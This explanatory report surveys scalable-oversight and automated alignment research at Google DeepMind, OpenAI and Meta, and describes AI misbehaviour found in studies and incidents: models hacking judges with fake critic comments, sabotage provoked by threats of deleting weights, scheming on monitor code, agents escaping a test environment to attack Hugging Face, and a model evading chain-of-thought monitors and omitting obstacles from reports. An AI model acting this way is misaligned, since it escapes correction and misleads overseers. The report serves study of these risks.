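Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct shows why. On sentences the AI got right, unaided raters scored 71.3%, raters with the evidence 79.3%, and raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts 86%. On sentences it got wrong, raters with the evidence scored 64.0%, against 61.5% for unaided raters, but those who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had the same effect. The raters had seen several warnings that the AI could be mistaken.

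This is overtrust, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. Shah and colleagues had warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. The experiment suggests that letting the AI do the searching and leaving the conclusion to the rater could reduce this danger. It is less clear how to do this for a proof or a safety argument, where the rater needs help with the reasoning itself.

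A larger run with the evidence-only assistant brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%, but Jain and colleagues accept that practice may explain some of the rise, because people from earlier rounds could take part. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered their accuracy. An assistant that helps novices can make experienced raters less accurate, so a developer would have to keep testing it as raters learn.

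### When training pushes against the judge

A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of outputs may not stay accurate during training, because the model changes its outputs to suit the judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still works under these conditions. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the model first criticised the solution, and it earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to evaluate the results.

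The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which is an example of reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in its training signal. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the model did not learn these tricks, though it still skipped steps.

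Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline and 74.7% for debate. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small. It matters more that debate held its accuracy as training continued, because a developer working on a task without known answers cannot see when accuracy has peaked and would not know when to stop training the baseline.

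Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's critiques. In early trials, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words per critique prevented this, but they also leave little space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking of the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They report the same problem in similar work by Wells and colleagues in 2026, where the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

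The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with one critique. Rebuttals made no difference with the untrained debaters in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but this result suggests they may be worth including once critics have learned to mislead the judge.

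Another experiment rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned this slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when it gave the verdict itself, which suggests that convincing the judge was harder than recognising the right answer. These results all come from an AI judge and mathematics, where a right answer exists. Kenton and colleagues say that persuasive falsehoods may be harder to detect in subjective areas.

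### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

The judge in that experiment was only moderately weaker than the model it supervised. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how oversight changes as that gap grows. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures ability in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten points in every eleven games. The study then considers a chain in which each supervised system then oversees a stronger one.

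With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. All four rates were lower for stronger systems. The figures depend on the rules of each game and on a simple model of how general ability turns into skill at oversight, so they do not predict how a real developer would fare. They still suggest that a large jump between model generations would be dangerous, even with the best of the four methods.

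### A judge who can be talked round

The other gap between AI and humans that matters is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) measured it in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

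The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but this does little to protect oversight because a judge's verdict enters training as soon as the judge gives it.

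The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

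The participants were giving opinions on policy and were not rewarded for finding a correct answer, so the study does not show that AI could persuade a careful judge to approve bad code. Even so, it is a strong reason not to let a judge hear only one AI. It also suggests that word limits might protect people as well as AI judges, though they would likewise make it harder for an honest debater to explain a complicated point.

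Supporters of debate reply that the deceiver would face an equally persuasive opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this situation. The 507-person trial comes closest to supporting the reply, because the same model argued in both conditions and people improved only when it had an opponent.

But equal skill is not enough if arguing for the truth gives neither side an advantage, because the two arguments then cancel out. Something like this happened when Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. Raters no longer overtrusted the AI, but their accuracy did not improve, even on sentences the AI had judged correctly. This was a weak version of debate, since the model was not trained to argue both sides and the text was so long that raters may have ignored it.

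*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway judges when the debaters are evenly matched. Two AIs argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim that might anchor the judge. Across 369 human judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was telling the truth. The study was too small to show an effect for any single trick.

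This is weaker evidence against the reply than it might seem. The opponent's speeches stayed the same after the rewriting, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacy or complain about the padding. The researchers had also kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They showed only that an opponent's presence does not neutralise a trick the opponent fails to address.

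It is less certain whether pointing out the trick would help. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, so some judges may have found fault with the side they had already rejected. Judges were also right far more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). The speaking order never varied within a story and there were only four stories, so some of that difference may come from the stories.

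In both human trials of full debates, the debaters followed instructions and had not been trained against the people judging them. Such training can make a model less willing to concede. Kenton and colleagues' critic at first conceded when a solution was right, but by the end of training it rarely conceded at all, even when prompted to be honest.

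## What has Google DeepMind's safety team done since 2025?

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have shifted much of their attention from methods for future superhuman AI to the Gemini models the company is building now. Shah and Farquhar described the change in a July 2026 summary on behalf of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. They write that the team is now "fully in the midgame" and concentrates more on getting its methods into production.

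### From future AI to current Gemini

The team used to avoid problems that were priorities for Gemini at the time, because they took a lot of effort and the team thought they were a poor guide to future risks. It preferred conceptual approaches that might still work on superintelligent AI. In a newer area of work, which it calls Deep Alignment, the team looks for projects that are likely to carry over to future systems, then works with the Gemini teams to put them into production.

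Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for this. First, they think current models probably resemble the later ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress on aligning today's models has a good chance of transferring to them. Second, early choices may affect how later systems turn out. Their example is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People can usually read it because models learned to write from human text, but careless training could make it harder to read. Third, they want to be prepared if progress is fast and near-future Gemini models "directly drive recursive AI research", in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. The company would then most need to align those models.

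The third reason is a more specific version of a concern in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, that AI might accelerate AI development. According to the summary, the company's own next models might now cause that acceleration. The overall plan has changed less. Shah and Farquhar still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of their vision, so automated alignment research presumably remains a secondary aim. They set no date for AI to be doing alignment research and no target for how much of it AI should do.

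Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seems to come from its initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to matter less. The researchers had not expected this, and warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

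Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that the obvious fix, removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data, often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include confusion about dates, negative emotion and blackmail in a highly contrived test. If even a simple fix can fail, researchers need a quick way to see what a change in training did to the model.

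### Agents that compare two models

Ordinary tests can only reveal problems that someone thought to test for. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that look for unexpected differences between two models, such as the same model before and after a safety technique is applied.

The agent starts with a sample prompt and access to both models. It writes its own prompts, requests up to five answers at a time from each model, compares them and decides what to try next. It has at most ten turns. Its instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to be wary of small samples. At the end, it either describes a difference and when it occurs, or reports that it found none. It sees only the models' answers, not their reasoning.

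The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of Gemini models and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the three most interesting findings. Many were quirks. For example, when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. Others had more to do with safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently added suicide helpline details when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro gave a short refusal. The findings held up when the researchers spot-checked them.

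They also tested the agent on differences they had planted. In one test, a model had a hidden instruction to reply in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words. The agent reported that the model used French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters and English for those over about 180, and this answer received full marks. The agent was generally better at finding the odd behaviour than at working out what triggered it. When the planted change was subtle, such as making answers about 10% longer, it almost always did better than an agent that could examine only one model. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models.

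The agent failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was female. It correctly noticed that the model gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to identify itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations, but none of its findings mentioned gender. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, whose training had also caused other changes that were easier to notice. That may well be right, but it is not very reassuring, because real training also changes many things at once, and a dangerous change could be among the harder ones to notice.

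These agents carry out a limited research task, in which they choose the questions while people choose which models to compare and decide whether a difference matters. Shah and Farquhar say the agents have already helped several Deep Alignment projects, although the original post calls the work a proof of concept. The post also suggests using the agents to study how training with debate affects a model's reasoning.

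### How Gram searches for sabotage

Gram (Gauging Realistic Agentic Misbehavior) tests whether a model will sabotage its work or its safeguards when it has the opportunity. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) covers 17 simulated situations in which Gemini works as a coding or research agent. Some give the model a reason to protect itself or seek power. In others, sabotage would help it complete a legitimate task in a way the user did not intend.

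Researchers supply a short description of each situation, and an AI auditor simulates it over many steps as the model responds. Gram builds on an existing tool called Petri, whose auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Google DeepMind post about this work, Petri's auditor sometimes writes misaligned reasoning into the start of the model's response. This makes it hard to tell what the model would have done by itself. Gram therefore has a setting in which the auditor only simulates the situation and watches.

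Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulations, and in up to 8% when the auditor provoked them. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness". Sometimes a model recognised that the situation was fictional and played the part of a misaligned AI. In other cases, it pursued its assigned goal so hard that it ignored the user's implied limits. The second tendency appears to grow stronger as models become more capable.

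A separate investigator agent looks for the cause of the misbehaviour. Because a simulation that adapts to the model is difficult to repeat exactly, the agent first builds a fixed copy of the situation, including the model's instructions and tools, and adjusts it until the misbehaviour recurs reliably. It then proposes possible causes and tests them by changing parts of the situation and running the model again.

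In one case, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The investigator found that removing a sentence about "wiping model weights" (deleting the model) reduced the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing language that described the model as a powerful agent in a sandboxed environment reduced it further.

Results like this help researchers separate a persistent goal from a reaction to the wording of a prompt, but the reaction can still be harmful. In the comments on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one of the researchers argues that a model that is too sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid them all. This seems right for an agent that works with little supervision, since an ordinary user could use such a phrase by accident.

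Gram's auditor also does a bounded research task. The investigator is closer to an automated alignment researcher, because it forms hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. But it starts from misbehaviour that has already turned up and answers a narrow question, and its developers still call it exploratory.

Shah and Farquhar say automated auditing is very tractable, but that it is unclear whether it matters for existential safety. Tests that could catch a model deliberately hiding its goals would matter a great deal, but they think building such tests looks intractable. Part of the difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested. In Gram, noticing this usually made Gemini behave more safely, but sometimes it behaved worse because it concluded that it was supposed to show how well it could deceive.

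### Can Gemini work on safety code?

Developers who want AI to help with alignment research need to know whether it would sabotage that research. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a second set of tests that check this directly, using coding tasks from Google DeepMind's real alignment research codebases. The tasks closely resemble the work the company gives AI internally. The researchers add no weaknesses to the code because the tasks already offer opportunities for sabotage.

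In one test, a model reviews changes to a program that monitors other models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of their own goals. One change upgrades the monitor to a newer model. A misaligned reviewer might look for an excuse to reverse the upgrade, because the program monitors models like the reviewer.

No Gemini model schemed unless the researchers added prompts that encouraged it. With prompts that encouraged agency or awareness of the situation but gave no hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten prompts. Across all models and types of prompt, scheming was most common in the tasks that involved monitors.

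This is better evidence than Gram provides about using Gemini for safety work today, because the tasks are real. The researchers also found that the models seldom suspected they were being tested. One reader pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found much higher suspicion in similar tests when it asked a model to tell a test from a comparable record of real use. A researcher agreed that this method would probably give a higher figure for Gemini too, but said the figure should count as an upper limit. A model can spot the test more easily when it knows that one of the two records must be a test.

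### Automatic raters and unpublished debates

The team also uses autoraters, which are language models that score text according to written instructions. When the researchers evaluated the model-comparison agents, an autorater gave half a mark for identifying the planted behaviour and half a mark for identifying its trigger. It gave only a quarter for either one if the answer was correct but too narrow. Shah and Farquhar describe another autorater that measures how readable a model's chain of thought is.

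Autoraters come closest to helping people judge, but they often make the judgment themselves and leave people to act on it. Shah and Farquhar think even approximate measurements of hard-to-define qualities can be very valuable, because they let the company make decisions cheaply where it previously needed an expert. As with human raters, collecting more ratings does not average out a consistent bias, so people still need to check samples of an autorater's work.

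Much less is public about debate, because most of the team's recent experiments on it were still unpublished in July 2026. In one public study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training slowed reward hacking in a Gemini model. Shah and Farquhar do not say whether the company uses debate to train the Gemini models it releases, so outsiders cannot tell how close the method is to practical use.

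### How much AI research does AI do at Google?

AI already does a lot of technical work at the company. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that thousands of Google employees use Argon, Google's newest model, for tasks such as coding and research. Argon agents are also helping to translate large programs into a different programming language, including some with more than 800,000 lines of code.

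Despite the widespread use of AI, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. If this is accurate, the recursive research that Shah and Farquhar want to prepare for has not yet begun in earnest.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the assessment of automation inside Google DeepMind is new, as is a broad assessment of the model's alignment. He argues that such broad assessments work only if a company has a strong safety culture, because they leave so much to the company's judgement. He also writes that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier models were, and that it is unclear how this affects the results. This awareness could make Gram-style audits less informative for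 the models where they matter most. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the level in its Frontier Safety Framework at which a model might be able to undermine human oversight.

Two researchers have also left the team. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, left in July 2026, according to Kiến Thức (2026). In September, he said publicly that AI could kill everyone. As DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports, he argued that researchers still know too little about making AI reliably follow human goals, and called on companies to slow their race, be more open and coordinate with each other.

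Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in August for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. He had enjoyed his old job but saw "a terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Recursive self-improvement was one of his main concerns, because researchers do not know how to keep AI systems aligned as they improve themselves. He wants AI development to be slow enough for alignment to keep up, and he wants researchers to find out how aligned current systems are. At METR, he plans to study where misalignment comes from in training and whether the field is on track to solve alignment.

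## What does OpenAI expect from an automated AI researcher by March 2028?

OpenAI expects that by March 2028 it will have an AI system that does AI research under human supervision. It hopes the system will work on alignment as well as on making models more capable. This is its second such deadline. The first, set in 2023, was for alignment alone, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for it in less than a year.

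### The Superalignment team

In 2022, OpenAI planned to hand almost all alignment research to AI but gave no dates. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. OpenAI gave the work to a new team under Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

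The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). OpenAI could make up for the system's merely human ability by running it on vast amounts of computing power.

People would first have to be able to trust the automated researcher, and the team proposed three steps towards this:

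1. Train it with the help of AI systems that assist in judging other AI systems, and study how this training carries over to tasks people cannot supervise.
2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether these methods catch the worst problems.

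OpenAI acknowledged that models might one day learn to detect and undermine supervision during training, which would break one of the plan's assumptions. Its standard for success was to convince the machine learning and safety community, with evidence, that it had solved the problem.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six unnamed people who said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its share of the regular quarterly budget was much smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but one said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote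 publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more. For example, if the total had doubled every year, a fixed yearly allocation equal to 5% of it in the first year would have been about 0.6% by the fourth.

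The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Anthropic later gave its automated researchers a similar problem. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for future ones.

### From an alignment researcher to a general one

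OpenAI's current targets are to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, announced them on a livestream in October 2025.

It is not clear how independent the second system is supposed to be. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes it as fully autonomous and able to run its own research projects. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported only that it would do more advanced research than the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, says it would work under human supervision. That wording would fit a system that carries out a project its supervisors have approved, but it might also fit one that chooses its own projects and reports the results. The post gives no test for deciding in March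 2028 whether OpenAI has succeeded.

Alignment is also now one of several uses for the system. OpenAI writes that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is plausible for much of the practical work, because an agent that can write code and run experiments to improve a model can do the same to study its misbehaviour. It is less plausible for the conceptual work, which Cotton-Barratt considers harder to automate.

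A system that was excellent at making models more capable but useless for alignment would have been a failure under the 2023 plan, but it could meet the 2028 target. The 2023 plan also aimed to solve the core alignment problems by July 2027. OpenAI now expects an automated researcher by March 2028, eight months later, and gives no date for solving alignment.

OpenAI has not accompanied the new target with a promise like its earlier 20% computing pledge. Altman said on the 2025 livestream that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure, but the September 2026 post does not reserve any of the company's computing power for alignment.

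### Has OpenAI built its research intern?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target, the intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on how much help the system can have. According to The Decoder's account of the target set in 2025, the intern would also significantly accelerate human research. OpenAI now says its figures are consistent with many employees' impression that agents are doing this.

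Many of the figures measure how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

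Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output for each human workday. But the figure measures how long agents run, so eight hours on a useless experiment count as much as eight hours on a good one.

The number of experiments per active experimenter was also at a record high in August. Agents may have contributed, but OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly since 2025, which would allow more experiments anyway. Changes in technical support are easier to credit to agents. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those questions.

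OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the six months before the post, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with working "under human direction", but it means researchers contributed to many of the agents' successes.

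Agents did little high-level planning. OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents produced more text in every category in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but planning remained a tiny share. The amount of text is a rough measure of planning, since a decision to drop a project may take only a sentence. But OpenAI says separately that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

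The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This is sensible for an accurate count, but it probably removes many of the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues consider most important for alignment. For example, an agent might conclude that a model behaved well because it is aligned rather than because it recognised a test, and there may be no agreed answer to check that conclusion against.

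### What agents could do by October

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports large improvements since March. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23%, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These tasks are still short compared with the few days' work in the definition of an intern. The median researcher was now using $2,400 of computing a day.

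"Jagged" refers to how much success varied between types of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's update and two articles about it: TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks.

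| Type of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers changed which tasks they delegated, so better task choices may explain part of the improvement. For example, if a researcher gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks writing code to serve models, the agents would succeed 52% of the time at the rates above. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring, they would succeed about 66% of the time without becoming more capable.

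The 29% for building environments matters most for alignment. OpenAI tests for misalignment by placing models in artificial situations, and it says that situations that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so someone has to keep building more realistic ones. The 29% covers all training and evaluation environments, and agents may do better or worse on those meant for alignment, but it suggests that people will have to do much of this work for now.

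Even so, researchers valued the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These trade-offs were hypothetical, and the researchers' colleagues complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. TechRadar adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

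If agents were already transforming research, OpenAI's models might be improving much faster than before. On OpenAI's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for frontier models since late 2024 is 14 points a year, but the two versions use different benchmarks, so the difference may mean little. The time agents run each day rose elevenfold, to 5.7 workdays per researcher, without a rise on a similar scale in the index. Agents could still be preventing a slowdown, or their work may take longer to affect released models.

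The Rundown AI also reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. The finding makes it more plausible that agents are speeding up AI development at OpenAI too, though it provides little evidence about work without clear goals.

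### How much of this is alignment research?

Neither set of headline figures measures how often agents succeed at alignment research or how much of their running time they spend on it. The November update's one figure for OpenAI's safety and alignment work measures human effort. Documented workweeks rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI hired people and moved existing researchers into the area, and growth accelerated after a security incident in July.

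This should reassure anyone worried that OpenAI is neglecting alignment, but it does not show that AI is taking over the work. Agents may be creating more safety problems for people to deal with, or making each researcher productive enough to justify hiring more. OpenAI's figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In interviews reported by iXBT, OpenAI researchers working on safety and on post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) said people had come up with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Researchers working on the initial training said they had developed some ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

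These are a few people's recollections, but they fit the concern that AI will contribute to capabilities before it contributes to alignment. Improvements to initial training usually lower an error rate or raise a benchmark score, so an agent can try many ideas and keep those that work. New alignment ideas often have no comparable score. One initial-training researcher thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had "no confidence" that this would last. The current division of work may therefore change by March 2028.

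More AI research would also mean more results for people to check. In October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians can agree that a sign is wrong, but a mistaken claim that a model will remain aligned in a new situation might go unnoticed until the model is in use, by which time other research could depend on it.

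### Pausing without knowing the way

OpenAI says in the September post that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, with AI systems that remain aligned as they build their successors. It says it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. It promises that if it cannot adequately safeguard a system, it will respond, possibly by slowing or stopping development. In November, it added that publishing its progress towards recursive self-improvement did not mean it intended to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

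This promise was tested in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though some other research continued. During the first two and a half weeks, it used most of the reinforcement learning runs on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, to test security and safety improvements.

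On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted Astra because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level of concern in the company's safety framework. Over the following week, Astra-class models received 59.2% less computing power in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total computing power fell by only about 2%.

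A pause on one model can thus leave the company training almost as much as before, and it does not automatically free chips or researchers for alignment. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how to use the computing power that new controls affect. One answer would be to reserve some of it for alignment in advance, with a clearer way of counting it than in 2023, but the post does not propose this.

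Pachocki discussed the dangers in another post the same day, *An Alien Mind*. Kahn reports that he considers the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. But Pachocki also argues that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Kahn calls the argument for building defences with more powerful AI circular. The plan could still work if AI becomes useful for defence and alignment before it becomes too hard to supervise, but Pachocki's account of monitoring makes that order less certain.

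On the 2025 livestream, he had described the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought as a central area of research. Leaving parts of the reasoning unsupervised during training was meant to give models less incentive to disguise it, so that researchers could learn more from reading it. In September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and some can complete complex tasks without writing any.

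GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Mowshowitz notes that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage when they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions.

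Leaving obstacles out of its reports would be a serious fault in an automated alignment researcher. If it reported that a safety method worked but did not mention that half the test runs had crashed, a human supervisor might approve the method based only on the runs that finished. OpenAI could find such omissions by comparing reports with complete records of the agents' actions, but at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, people would need other AI systems to do most of the reading. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. The September post does not say how much confidence OpenAI would need before letting an automated researcher work on alignment.

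## What do Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon plan?

Meta and xAI use AI to filter conversations and watch for misbehaviour, but neither company's current safety policy includes a role for AI in alignment research. Two researchers at Meta, however, have argued that people and AI should do AI research together, including safety research. Microsoft's AI chief talks mostly about keeping AI under human control.

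The policies are frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer promises to apply. Microsoft says its framework stems from voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other developers made in May 2024. A company may be doing alignment research that isn't in its framework. For example, Google DeepMind's plan for amplified oversight comes from a research paper rather than its framework.

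### What AI does in Meta's safety work

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, added loss of control to the risks the company tracks. Meta uses the term to mean that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The company focuses on its ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in use, both of which would have to fail before people lost control.

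Meta already uses AI for monitoring. Its LlamaFirewall tool screens a model's inputs and audits the model's chain of thought, partly to catch prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) adds that automated systems monitor live traffic for problems that testing missed.

According to the same post, Meta used to teach its models to handle specific situations one by one, such as when to refuse a request. With Muse Spark, a model that can reason, it also taught the reasons behind the rules so that the model could handle situations nobody had foreseen. People still write the principles and test them against real-world scenarios, but the model does more of the work of applying them.

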